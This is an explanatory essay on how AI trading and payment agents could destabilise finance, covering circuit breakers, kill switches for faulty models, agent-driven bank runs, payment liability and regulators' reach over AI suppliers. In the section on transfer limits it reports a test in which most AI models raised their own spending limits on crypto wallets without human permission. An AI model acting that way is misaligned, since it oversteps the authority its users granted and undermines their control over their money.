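A circuit breaker might cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. Suppose the index is down 6% and an investor needs to sell that afternoon. Because trading may soon halt, the investor has good reason to sell now. The sale pushes the index closer to the 7% threshold, and other investors then face the same choice. Economists call this the magnet effect.

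*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how the prospect of a halt affects trading. Investors can't adjust their holdings to new information during a halt, so they want to hold less when one is near, and the price has to drop further to attract buyers. The model predicts that volatility and trading will both rise as the market nears the threshold, and the researchers found this pattern in American futures data from 2013 to 2020. The threshold's effect is hard to separate from that of the crisis itself, because the index gets close to a 7% fall only on terrible days.

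China's experience also suggests a magnet effect. In January 2016 it introduced a market-wide breaker with a 5% threshold. The breaker stopped trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. Chen argues that 5% was too tight for a market that ordinarily moves so much. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that rose to their individual price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull towards those ceilings became six times stronger when the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold.

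By contrast, Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 brief trading interruptions on two large European venues and found that trading slowed near the threshold and falling prices began to reverse. The result was the same whether or not traders knew where the threshold was, and whether or not high-frequency traders were very active.

The American working group also found no magnet effect, since the index fell past 7% and settled at various levels without being drawn to 13%. But that is weak evidence about whether selling sped up on the way to 7%, and on three of the four days there was hardly any approach to study. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes the research results as inconsistent. Rules differ between exchanges, market-wide halts are very rare, and many early studies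 used daily prices, which can't show what traders did in the last few minutes.

The findings may be compatible, because an investor who expects a pause of a few minutes has little reason to rush to trade, while one who expects the market to close for the day may have a strong reason. If so, short pauses are safer for a market full of AI agents, which can calculate their distance from a published threshold at every moment. The theoretical study *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* also suggests triggering halts by volatility instead of by a price level, so that traders have no fixed price at which to expect a halt.

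### A kill switch for faulty models

Breeden wanted research into whether markets need a way to restrict or halt all trading when faulty AI models set off a crash. In the Reuters report *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers described such controls as under consideration, but most of the practical questions are still open.

The Bank of England's AI Consortium had already discussed some of these difficulties in February 2026. According to the minutes, members were concerned that agents may shorten decision times so much that they challenge kill switches and circuit breakers. Some also worried about side effects, such as a switch that shuts down a faulty system but blocks payments across the financial system. Others asked whether AI poses any new danger compared with older trading algorithms. The reply was that AI agents can respond differently to the same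 inputs and operate on a larger scale. These were individual members' views, not official policy.

The concern that controls act too slowly applies to those that wait for a person, but less to automatic ones. The American circuit breaker took one second to halt trading on 16 March 2020, and the futures exchange's software stopped a collapse within a few seconds in 2010. Identifying a particular model as the cause takes longer.

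A steep fall in prices could trigger a halt. It is easy to detect, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with a model. If the central bank statement in the earlier example had really been bad news, the sixty agents on the newly updated model would have sent the same £3 billion of sell orders.

Officials could rely on the AI company to report a fault, though it might learn of the problem later than traders did. They could also ask several firms to run the same inputs through the previous version of the model, which would take minutes if the firms had prepared. If the old version would have held the bonds, the update probably caused the sales. But a change in behaviour isn't necessarily a fault, because the new version might have read the statement correctly when the old one would have misread it.

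Trading venues could block one model's orders only if each order carried an agent identifier linked to the model version. Firms that expected a block would have a strong reason to mislabel their orders.

Alternatively, the AI company could stop running the model for all its customers. This would take effect in every country at once and would not require orders to be labelled. But hospitals and programmers would also lose access, as would bank staff using the same model to investigate the crisis. Orders that agents had already placed would stay in the market with nobody managing them. This would not work for models whose weights anyone can download, because firms run those on their own computers.

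One strength of the American circuit breaker is that it halts trading automatically, so nobody has to make the decision on the day. In the gilt example, the agents sell £300 million a minute, and the sell-off would be over by the end of a ten-minute meeting. An official would also hesitate to blame a company's product on thin evidence, since a mistake could cost the company and its customers a lot of money.

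Software could automatically impose a short pause, and an official could decide within a few minutes whether to extend it. If the official did nothing, trading would resume. The American data systems run circuit breaker tests four times a year. A kill switch for models would also need rehearsals, and these would have to include AI companies as well as exchanges and brokers.

Stopping AI agents across a market could leave firms with unhedged positions. Suppose a dealer's agent has just bought £200 million of gilts from a pension fund and is about to sell futures to hedge against a fall in their price. If officials stop the agent between the two trades, the dealer bears the whole risk, and a 2% fall costs it £4 million. If officials stopped many dealers' agents because of a problem with one model, firms whose agents were working properly could also lose money.

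Officials might let agents make only trades that reduce their positions. That would allow the dealer to hedge, but it would also allow funds to keep selling their gilts, which is how the trouble started, so the rule would need to cap how fast each agent could sell. Lenders can also still demand cash during a halt from borrowers who can't sell anything to raise it.

### Markets that no single switch can reach

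Even within one country, a halt has to cover every venue where the same risk is traded. American exchanges share thresholds only during regular hours, and *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a reform proposal by the trading firm Optiver, pointed out that coordinated rules do not apply before the opening. Outside the United States, venues generally choose their own thresholds, as Markets Media explained using the London Stock Exchange as an example.

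Much of finance doesn't take place on an exchange that a regulator could halt. Currencies and most government bonds, for example, trade over the counter, which means dealers and clients trade directly with one another. A regulator could order the dealers it supervises to stop quoting prices, but foreign dealers might continue.

The pound's sudden fall on 7 October 2016 shows how a halt on an exchange can affect such a market. Sterling lost about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading, then quickly recovered much of the loss. The BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) attributed the fall to several factors, including the quiet hour and a rush of automatic sell orders. During the fall, the futures exchange automatically paused trading in sterling futures, but the much larger currency market stayed open. Some dealers are thought to use futures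 prices to guide their own. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018), published on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, says the pause may therefore have led them to withdraw, though nobody can say how much this mattered.

The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* reports that dealers in sterling derivatives could hedge only 31% of their trades with clients during the crash. Hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders increased their share of buying from a typical 35% to 98%, but they bought too little to stop the fall. If many of those buyers had been AI agents running on one model, a kill switch for that model could have removed the last buyers in the market.

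Crypto markets never close, so they have no daily closing price from which to measure a 7% fall. An exchange could use a moving average instead, as the American price bands do. The larger problem is that the same token trades on many exchanges in many countries, and some of those exchanges are programs on a blockchain that no operator can pause. An agent that can't sell shares might raise cash by selling crypto at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when few officials are at work.

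### Stopping everyone, stopping one model or slowing all orders

| Measure | What officials must know | What it would do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all trading | That prices or volatility have crossed a limit | Give firms time to check their agents and find buyers | Firms that need cash can't sell, and trading moves to markets still open |
| Stop agents on one model | Which model is faulty and which orders come from it | Leave everyone else free to trade | Officials blame the wrong model, or remove buyers along with sellers |
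| Slow all orders | That buyers are running short | Let buyers catch up while trading continues | Hedging takes longer, and traders may leave for faster venues |

Stopping one model looks like the most precise option, but regulators don't know enough to do it in the first few minutes. It would be more useful a few hours later, once firms had traced Tuesday's sales to Monday's update. Officials could then keep that version out of trading while the supplier repaired it, to prevent the same thing from happening on Wednesday.

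Slowing all orders is a good option for the first few minutes. A venue could replace continuous trading with auctions held every few minutes. Sifat and Mohamad describe a 1992 proposal by the economist Ananth Madhavan to do this instead of halting trading, with a trigger based on recent volume and the gap between buying and selling prices. Unlike a halt, an auction can still produce a price when dealers refuse to quote.

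Suppose the sixty agents send £300 million of sell orders a minute for ten minutes, while buyers willing to pay close to the normal price arrive at £100 million a minute. In continuous trading, £2 billion of the sales find no such buyer in that time, and the price drops until somebody buys the bonds. If the venue gathers orders for half an hour instead, £3 billion of buy orders arrive, enough to match all the sell orders. The calculation assumes that buyers keep coming and that no more sellers join. A long wait might frighten buyers away and lead more holders to sell, so a venue would probably begin with shorter auctions and publish the imbalance to attract buyers.

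If the agents were right about the bad news, an auction would let the price fall to its new level. The sellers would have to wait a little, but nobody would have to decide whether the agents' model was faulty.

### Protection that needs no diagnosis

Breeden's list of possible safeguards also included making markets resilient enough to cope with AI agents. Regulators can work on that before a crisis, using tools they already apply to other risks.

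Margin, the cushion that a lender requires a borrower to provide, can force a fund to sell. Suppose a fund owns £100 million of gilts, has borrowed £90 million to buy them, and must keep its stake at 10% or more of its holdings. If gilts fall by 5%, the holdings are worth £95 million and the stake is £5 million. To get back to 10%, the fund has to sell £45 million of gilts, and its agent will do so however well it understands the market. A fund that had borrowed £80 million would have a £15 million stake after the same fall and wouldn't have to sell.

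A lender that raises margin during a crash forces its borrowers to sell, so regulators would need to require higher margin in calm periods. Cash reserves also reduce forced selling, because a fund that can meet a lender's demand in cash doesn't need to sell bonds right away. More capital would let dealers buy more before they reach their own limits. In 2010 the intermediaries' limits were small compared with what one fund wanted to sell.

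These protections work in over-the-counter markets and at night, and equally well against people, old algorithms and AI agents. A firm can't avoid them by relabelling its orders. But funds that borrow less and dealers that hold more capital earn less in ordinary years. They may also trade less, which could leave fewer buyers on a normal day. Many borrowers would also be outside the reach of any one country's regulators.

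Auctions and larger cushions would not have stopped the sixty agents either, if the funds behind them had no debt and chose to sell. But larger cushions would have kept the first £3 billion of sales from forcing other funds to sell, and auctions would have given buyers time to absorb those sales.

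## AI agents that move deposits and make payments

The sixty trading agents in the gilt example belonged to regulated firms, which had given them logins, limits and a responsible manager. Households and companies can also use agents, often from software companies that no financial regulator oversees. The customer's bank may not know that an agent is acting, whom it is acting for, or what it has permission to do.

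How much the bank can tell depends on how the agent reaches the account.

| Route to the account | What the bank can see |
|---|---|
| The bank provides the agent | The agent, the customer, the permissions and the log |
| Another company's agent uses an official interface, with its own access code | The company and the access the customer granted, but usually not the customer's instructions |
| The agent signs in to the bank's website with the customer's password | Someone who looks like the customer |

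Fraud software may catch an agent that signs in with a password if the agent types faster than a person could or connects from a data centre. An agent that runs on the customer's own laptop leaves fewer clues.

PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two problems that officials now want to solve. A financial institution has to be accountable for the agents it deploys and determine whether a customer's agent has authority to move money. The firm-level controls described earlier address the first problem but do little to address the second.

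### What Michael Barr reported and what Barr fears

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said on 16 November 2026 that major banks were finding agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts (Barr, 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*). The banks could not verify that the agents were genuine, that the customers had consented, or that the actions matched the customers' instructions. Such an agent could belong to a thief or to the customer. *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026) noted that Barr did not name the banks.

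In the future, agents could also cause a bank run. Barr said agents could detect differences in interest rates, or signs that a bank was in trouble, and move deposits without waiting for their owners. A run might then "unfold in minutes", too fast for banks' usual cash management to handle or for regulators to step in. Nobody has yet observed a run by agents, although banks have already seen the unexplained agents.

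Barr called for strict authentication, explicit consent to specific actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. A rule might forbid an agent to pay anyone new, while a value might be a trained reluctance to deceive the bank. These safeguards would work well against an impostor but would do less to stop a run, because most of the agents would be acting for real customers who wanted their money out.

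### How a bank run works

Banks let depositors withdraw money at any time but lend most of it for years. Goldstein (2025) called this liquidity transformation and placed it at the core of banking. It helps both depositors and borrowers, but it is also why a sound bank can fail.

A bank might have $100 of deposits, $20 of cash and $85 of loans. The borrowers will eventually repay in full, but anyone buying the loans today will pay only 80 cents on the dollar. If depositors withdraw $40, the bank pays out its cash and sells $25 of loans to raise the other $20. That leaves $60 of loans to cover the remaining $60 of deposits.

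If depositors withdraw $50, the bank has to sell $37.50 of loans. That leaves $47.50 to cover the remaining $50 of deposits, so the people who stayed will lose money. A depositor should therefore stay if they expect less than 40% of deposits to be withdrawn, and otherwise withdraw quickly. Danielsson described the same choice between running and staying for investors. The quality of the loans is the same whether depositors run or stay.

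Rajan and Ruaño (2026) point out in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* that the theory of bank runs explains why depositors run but gives little idea of how fast the belief in a run spreads. They built a simulation to study this. The simulated bank pays out cash first, then sells assets at a discount, and can process only a limited number of withdrawals at a time. A language model plays the depositors, who differ in how much they trust the bank's figures and other people's messages. The messages travel through a network based on Twitter activity in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

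### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors, and had put much of their money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. Datos Insights' *The Coming Epistemological Crisis Will Test Banking’s Trust Infrastructure* cites that figure as a warning about digital banking, and Bloomberg's *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026) puts the withdrawals at a quarter of the bank's deposits. The bank expected customers to withdraw about $100 billion more on 10 March, but regulators closed it that morning.

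In *Digital Bank Holidays*, Allen argues that the uninsured depositors formed an unusually close group and would have heard the news quickly even without smartphones and social media, which many people blamed for the speed of the run. Allen therefore considers the role of technology "likely overstated". A review of research published by BIS found that where technology affected recent runs, it did so more by spreading information than by speeding up withdrawals. It also found that companies were the depositors most likely to run.

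In 2023, a company's finance director could already send $10 million in a few minutes. Hearing the rumour, calling investors and deciding what to do took hours, and an agent could cut that to seconds. If many companies' agents ran on the same model, they might also judge the rumour the same way. Regulators worry about this kind of correlated behaviour in trading.

### How long the money lasts

A bank can meet withdrawals for a period equal to its liquid assets divided by the rate of withdrawals. The table applies this to a hypothetical American bank with $50 billion of deposits. The bank has $3 billion of cash at the Federal Reserve and $7 billion of government bonds, and its other assets are loans.

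| Speed of withdrawals | Cash lasts | Cash and bonds last |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion over 30 days | 9 days | 30 days |
| A quarter of deposits in ten hours, similar to Silicon Valley Bank's first day | 2 hours 24 minutes | 8 hours |
| 2.4 times that speed, similar to what Silicon Valley Bank expected next | 1 hour | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Half of deposits in ten minutes | 72 seconds | 4 minutes |

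International rules are based on the pace in the first row. They require large banks to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress. In their Systemic Risk Centre article, Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that this will give enough protection once AI manages banks' own cash.

The last row assumes that agents control half of the deposits and that the payment system can carry $25 billion in ten minutes. Neither is realistic today. Under these assumptions, the bank runs out of cash after 72 seconds while it still owns $7 billion of bonds. Selling those bonds normally brings in cash the next day, so the bank's survival would depend mainly on how quickly it could borrow against them.

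### Whether agents would run

Bill Foster, a Democratic member of Congress from Illinois, raised this danger five months before Barr. "I don't think that we are prepared for an agentic AI bank run," he told the heads of the American banking regulators on 4 June 2026. He believes Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds if its customers had used agents. In an interview with Banking Dive, he imagined every customer's agent with a standing order to withdraw the money at the first rumour of trouble.

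Experts consulted by American Banker thought bank runs caused by AI agents were possible but unlikely (Crosman, 2026, *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*). They said technical hurdles and depositors' inertia would keep Meta's Muse assistant, or a similar agent, from emptying consumers' accounts any time soon.

To move a household's savings, an agent needs an account at another bank, a way to pass the login checks, and a transfer limit high enough to be useful. These technical hurdles are considerable, but some may not last. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) suggested that identity checks may not stop AI tools from opening accounts once a customer has uploaded the documents.

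Most people also leave their deposits where they are, even when they could earn much more elsewhere. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026) quotes a Financial Times figure that customers of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo keep about $1.6 trillion in accounts that pay no interest. Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* compares the 0.1% that American checking accounts pay on average with the 3.3% to 5.0% available elsewhere. On $10,000, that is $10 a year compared with $330 to $500.

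Mukherjee (2026), in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, argues that banks can no longer profit from this inertia. Deposits now stay where they are unless the customer moves them, but an agent told to find the best rate would move them without further action from the customer. Inertia would then delay the adoption of such agents, but it would not make customers who use them any less likely to leave in a crisis.

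When depositors steadily look for better interest, the bank is not facing a run and can respond by paying more. But once it has lost its most patient depositors, it has less protection if a rumour starts.

The experts' argument is also about consumers, and it's weaker for companies. If 1,000 companies each withdrew $12.5 million from the bank in the table, it would lose a quarter of its deposits, as Silicon Valley Bank did on the first day of its run. Companies employ people to manage their cash, and Datos Insights expects commercial treasury systems that already automate some of this work to react to algorithmic signals. A run by millions of household agents looks unlikely in the near future, but far less would have to change for the software of a few hundred nervous finance departments to cause one.

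### Controls at the account

**Consent for each action** is little trouble for rare, large transfers but tiresome for routine purchases such as groceries. It would also make transfers that take seconds take minutes or hours, since some customers will be asleep or in a meeting when the request arrives. But a customer whose phone displays "Your bank may be in trouble. Move $80,000?" will probably agree, so consent would probably not stop a run, which happens because many customers want to move their money at once.

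**Agent credentials** would help the bank know whom it is dealing with. A credential could state whom the agent represents, what it may do, how much it may send and when its authority ends. The bank would check the credential each time the agent sent an instruction, and the customer could cancel it. If the credential also included an agent identifier, the bank could tell how much of a sudden outflow came from agents. The payments industry has begun to build such credentials. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists AgentKit, a product that World and Coinbase launched in March 2026 to identify "human-backed agents".

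It is difficult to decide who may refuse an agent. American banks are limiting agents' access while competing with stablecoin and crypto firms for deposits, according to International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026). A bank that blocks an agent it can't verify may be protecting the customer from theft, but it is also protecting deposits on which it pays almost no interest. Customers whose agents are blocked may give the agents their passwords, which would leave the bank knowing less than before. A regulator could require banks to admit any agent that met a published standard.

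**Transfer limits** work best for households. If the imaginary bank had two million household customers and limited each one's agent to sending $2,000 a day, the agents could withdraw at most $4 billion a day in total. The same limit would stop a company from paying its staff. A bank could instead let a company's agent pay employees and regular suppliers freely, but limit transfers to the company's own accounts at other banks, which is where money goes in a run. That limit would also obstruct a treasurer who only wanted a better interest rate.

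The bank itself must enforce an AI agent's spending limit. Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models raised their own spending limits on Circle cryptocurrency wallets without human permission, but does not describe the test.

**Delays** give the bank time to borrow and its customers time to reconsider. A wait of several hours on large transfers would make little difference to most savings, but it could ruin a house purchase. If agents know the level of withdrawals that triggers a delay, they have a reason to withdraw just before it is reached, much like traders near a trading halt. The extreme version is a bank holiday, in which the government closes the banks, as it did across the United States in March 1933. That would stop any run, but it would also stop people from receiving wages and paying rent.

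None of these controls would cover money that has already left the banks. According to Charles, AI bots have made more than 138 million transactions through Coinbase's x402 payment protocol. Foster pointed out that issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, can also suffer runs.

A bank facing damaging rumours can also try to reassure people. *Bank Run, Interrupted*, a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, uses a language model to simulate human depositors who see a viral panic post, and varies the tone, strength and content of the bank's messages to them. An AI agent might respond more to figures it can check, such as how much cash the bank has and how much it can borrow. Publishing those figures would help a strong bank, but showing that a weak bank's cash was shrinking by the minute would encourage withdrawals.

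### Deposit insurance and emergency loans

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation insures each depositor for up to $250,000 at each bank, so most households have no financial reason to join a bank run. Developers could easily make their agents check this limit before moving deposits. Otherwise, an agent with standing instructions to withdraw at any rumour would move fully insured savings without making them safer, and the bank would still have to find the cash.

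Companies usually hold more in deposits than the insured amount. An agent could spread a company's $10 million over 40 banks so that all of it was insured, and the IMF paper lists diversification among the criteria that customers might set. The company would then be less likely to withdraw its money in a panic. The government could instead raise the insurance limit, but banks would have to pay for the extra insurance, and large depositors would have less reason to avoid reckless banks. In March 2023 the authorities protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, but only after the bank had failed.

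A bank that is sound but short of cash can borrow from the central bank. In the United States, it borrows from the Federal Reserve's discount window by pledging bonds or loans as security. Preparing to borrow takes time because the Federal Reserve needs a legal claim on the assets and has to decide how much to lend against them. Silicon Valley Bank had prepared little before its run and could not arrange to borrow enough in time.

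Preparing to borrow from the Federal Reserve could allow the imaginary bank to meet its withdrawals. If the Federal Reserve would lend 95% of the value of the bank's $7 billion in bonds and 70% of the value of its $24 billion in loans, the bank could borrow $23.45 billion. With its $3 billion of cash, it could then pay out the full $25 billion in the table's last row, provided the borrowed money arrived within 72 seconds.

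The Federal Reserve currently relies on bank balance sheets that may be three months old. Foster wants regulators to have real-time dashboards of every bank's pledgeable assets, so that officials can see what a small bank could offer as security if a run begins at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The biggest banks already have such software for their own use. For the others, Foster suggests a free, open-source package to handle accounting, compliance and reporting, and proposes that AI coding agents write the first version.

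Foster wants standard definitions as well as common software, because banks can file reports in the same format and still define a troubled mortgage differently. The software would also create a new risk, since one flaw in it could affect thousands of banks. Foster answers that defenders would know which software to protect first.

A dashboard is worth having even if agents never cause a run, because officials were already short of current information in 2023. But preparation matters more, because a dashboard only displays the assets, and someone still has to value the loans, sign the papers and approve the funds.

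The last of these steps could be automatic, like the emergency facilities that Danielsson proposed for markets. But a program that releases money in seconds can't easily distinguish a sound bank from an insolvent one. Lending to an insolvent bank lets the fastest depositors withdraw all their money and leaves a larger loss for the deposit insurer and slower uninsured depositors. Supervisors could reduce that risk by setting each bank's credit line in advance and cutting it if the bank's condition worsens.

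There is also disagreement about how banks should treat such a credit line in normal times. In *Former Richmond Fed chief to oppose discount window reform*, Koroes (2026) reported that Jeffrey Lacker, former head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, thought it "unwise" to count unused borrowing capacity towards banks' prudential requirements. Counting it would encourage banks to prepare, but they might keep less cash of their own and depend on the central bank sooner.

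### Who pays for a mistaken payment

Most agents that handle money will mainly pay invoices and shop. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* gives the example of an agent that pays every supplier invoice matching an approved purchase order. Nobody confirms individual payments, because the agent interprets standing objectives.

British law gives customers much stronger rights to a refund for payments they did not authorise. When an agent makes the payment, it can be hard to decide whether the customer authorised it, for example if a company lets its agent pay approved suppliers up to £10,000 each.

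| What happened | Did the company authorise the payment? | Who was well placed to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief's agent used a stolen password to send £8,000 | No | The bank, and whoever lost the password |
| The company's agent paid a supplier £12,000 | It authorised the agent, but not this amount | Whoever was supposed to enforce the limit |
| The agent misread an £800 invoice and paid £8,000 | Arguably | The agent's developer |
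| The agent paid a forged £8,000 invoice | Arguably | The developer, and the bank that received the money |

If the law treated every payment within the limit as authorised, customers would bear the cost of errors in software they can't inspect. If it treated the last two payments as unauthorised, banks would have to pay for mistakes by agents they neither built nor chose, and would probably block more agents. Making developers pay would give them a reason to fix the errors, though a small developer may not have the money.

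Existing security checks do not prove that a customer approved an agent's payment. Under UK and EU rules, a payment firm must apply strong customer authentication when a user initiates an electronic payment (Freshfields, 2026). This typically means a password plus a code sent to a phone. If the agent can read the customer's messages, it can enter the code itself, so the check shows only that the agent has access. Pinsent Masons thinks these requirements poorly suit agents that carry out many transactions for a consumer, and expects new rules on consent and a clear division of liability.

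In March 2026 Britain's FCA said it would consider whether payments by AI agents need new or different regulation. Payment Expert (2026) called this a notable step beyond the FCA's usual practice of applying existing rules to new technology. In the same month, the Competition and Markets Authority confirmed that existing consumer law applies to transactions made by AI agents. The Treasury then asked about authentication and liability for agents' payments in a consultation that, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting, ran from 14 July to 6 October. Ashfords reports that the government's plan for AI in financial services identifies uncertainty over liability, consent and fraud as a material barrier to adoption.

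According to The Fine Print (2026), a legal blog, new EU payment rules will make technical suppliers liable for direct financial damage, up to the value of each affected transaction, if they fail to support strong customer authentication. This could help when a password is stolen, but not when an AI agent misreads an invoice.

Businesses are responding to AI agents before the law does. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* describes some online platforms that restrict agents and others that have changed their fraud and chargeback practices to accommodate agents. In April 2026 American Express introduced purchase protection for agents, which The Payments Association calls the first from a card scheme. Such schemes can compensate customers quickly, but each covers only its own cards and can change its terms.

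Liability rules would do little to stop a bank run. If a company's agent misreads a rumour and moves £10 million from one bank to another, the company still has the money, so nobody owes it a refund. The first bank's other depositors and its borrowers bear the cost, and they have no contract with the company or with whoever built its agent.

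## Legal powers and supervisory capacity

Suppose that at 2:30 p.m. on that Tuesday, officials at the Bank of England learned that sixty trading agents had sold gilts because of an overnight update to their foundation model. They would want the firms' agent logs and the AI company's records of the update, and they would want to keep the new version from trading on Wednesday. British law already lets regulators demand the logs and order the firms to suspend their agents, but it gives them much less power over the AI company.

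### Who has to obey a financial regulator

Financial regulators get most of their powers through licensing. A company needs permission to take deposits, trade for clients or run an exchange, and in return it must answer the regulator's questions and obey its orders. A company that only supplies software to a bank usually needs no permission.

| | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | The Bank of England and FCA can demand records and restrict its business | The European Central Bank or a national regulator can do the same | The Federal Reserve, OCC or FDIC can do the same |
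| Broker | FCA has similar powers | National regulator | SEC and the brokers' own regulator |
| Exchange | FCA can suspend trading in a security | National regulator can suspend trading in a security | SEC can suspend trading in a security for up to ten business days |
| Cloud provider | Direct oversight only after designation | Direct oversight only after designation | Bank regulators can examine its services to banks; the SEC has no equivalent power |
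| AI developer | As for cloud providers; none of the specialists designated | As for cloud providers; none of the specialists designated | No routine oversight |
| Individual with an agent | Mainly through the broker or bank, or an investigation of misconduct | Same | Same |

In an emergency, the FCA could order each of the sixty firms to suspend its agent immediately, whoever had built it. Officials wouldn't need the AI company's cooperation, but they would have to justify sixty separate orders, because each firm could challenge its own before a tribunal. A hedge fund run from Connecticut would be harder for the FCA to control. If the fund traded gilts through a London dealer, the FCA could tell the dealer to refuse the agent's trades, provided the dealer could identify them.

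Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act also contains a little-used power to demand information from companies that serve regulated firms, if the service or its failure would be likely to seriously threaten financial stability. This power might cover an AI company in a crisis, but it would produce only information, and enforcing the demand against a company with no British office could take a long time.

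American bank regulators can examine some services that outside companies perform for banks, just as they could if the banks did the work themselves. It is less clear whether this power covers general-purpose AI models, and it does not extend to services performed for hedge funds. The SEC can subpoena an AI company's records while investigating a suspected breach of securities law, but sixty lawful sales of the same bond would not be grounds for such an investigation.

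### Bringing technology suppliers under oversight

Britain and the EU have both created ways to oversee suppliers that hold no financial licence. The British regime covers critical third parties, which are outside suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. Regulators usually recommend a supplier to the Treasury, which consults the supplier, checks it against criteria in the law and decides whether to designate it. HM Treasury (2024) expected each recommendation to take around six months, so the Treasury could not designate an AI company in the middle of a sell-off.

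The critical third parties regime began in January 2025, but the Treasury designated no firms for eighteen months. The first designations, on 13 July 2026, covered the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer.

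Regulators can demand information from a designated supplier, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares the six fundamental rules for suppliers with the high-level principles that financial firms already follow. The law also lets regulators direct a designated supplier to do or stop doing something. If an AI developer were designated, they could perhaps order it to stop offering a faulty version to financial firms.

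The regime applies only to services that matter to the whole financial system, and only to the legal entity the Treasury names. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all develop AI models, but the Treasury designated particular subsidiaries for their cloud services. If a bank uses another company's model through Amazon's cloud, regulators can question Amazon about the hosting, but the company that trained the model remains outside the regime.

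Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), three authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, designate critical technology providers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they start with the registers of technology contracts that financial firms maintain. They then consider how much damage a provider's failure would do, how important the dependent firms are, what those firms use the service for, and how easily they could replace it. Since the registers have no category for AI models, this method may understate dependence on a developer whose model reaches banks through a cloud company.

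The first EU list of critical technology suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including cloud companies, data centre operators and telecoms firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. The authorities update it every year. Morgan Lewis's *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025) argued that some suppliers not on the list could also meet the criteria, and that regulators might reach a supplier's own suppliers by examining its subcontracting.

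EU supervisors can analyse a listed supplier's risks and inspect its premises, as PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* describes. They then make recommendations, which the supplier can decline if it gives reasons. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks stop using the service. This is a strong threat, but carrying it out against a supplier that hundreds of banks depend on could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

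Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that DORA oversight was likely to extend to specialist AI developers, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) linked this to financial firms' growing dependence on AI companies. Suppliers can also volunteer for designation.

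There is good evidence of that dependence. The October survey by the Bank of England and FCA found third-party AI in 53% of the systems firms considered most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). European Central Bank research in November found that firms could face shared risks even when they used the same technology for different tasks (EconoTimes, 2026, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*).

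But designation would solve only part of the problem with agents, because both regimes are mainly about keeping services running. In a letter to Parliament in April 2026, Breeden said the Treasury could designate an AI supplier if its services would threaten financial stability "were those AI services to fail or experience disruption". On the Tuesday of the gilt sell-off, though, the model kept working. Regulators could still use their information powers to ask a designated developer about the update, but they would need to decide that similar behaviour by many customers' agents counts as a risk of the service.

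### The charge of "wait and see"

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee said it wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and the FCA to publish practical guidance on consumer protection and managers' responsibilities.

Breeden's reply listed several years of work. A 2022 discussion paper asked firms whether existing rules obstructed the safe use of AI, and many said no. New principles on managing models followed in 2023. They apply to any technology, though the Bank included points relevant to AI. It had since held meetings with firms, set up its AI Consortium and helped industry groups write guidance.

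Breeden agreed that stress testing was valuable but didn't promise the dedicated test that the committee wanted. The Bank would instead include AI in its broader scenarios and simulate markets of AI agents. Breeden said Treasury officials were still collecting evidence on critical third parties.

The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was partly satisfied with the Bank but said she was perplexed by the Treasury's "apparent inertia", according to Reuters. She said the regime's powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable".

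Most of the work Breeden described at the Bank was studying AI and giving advice about it. Very little of it changed what firms had to do. The committee was right about that, although the Bank could reasonably defend itself by pointing to the limited use of agents at the time.

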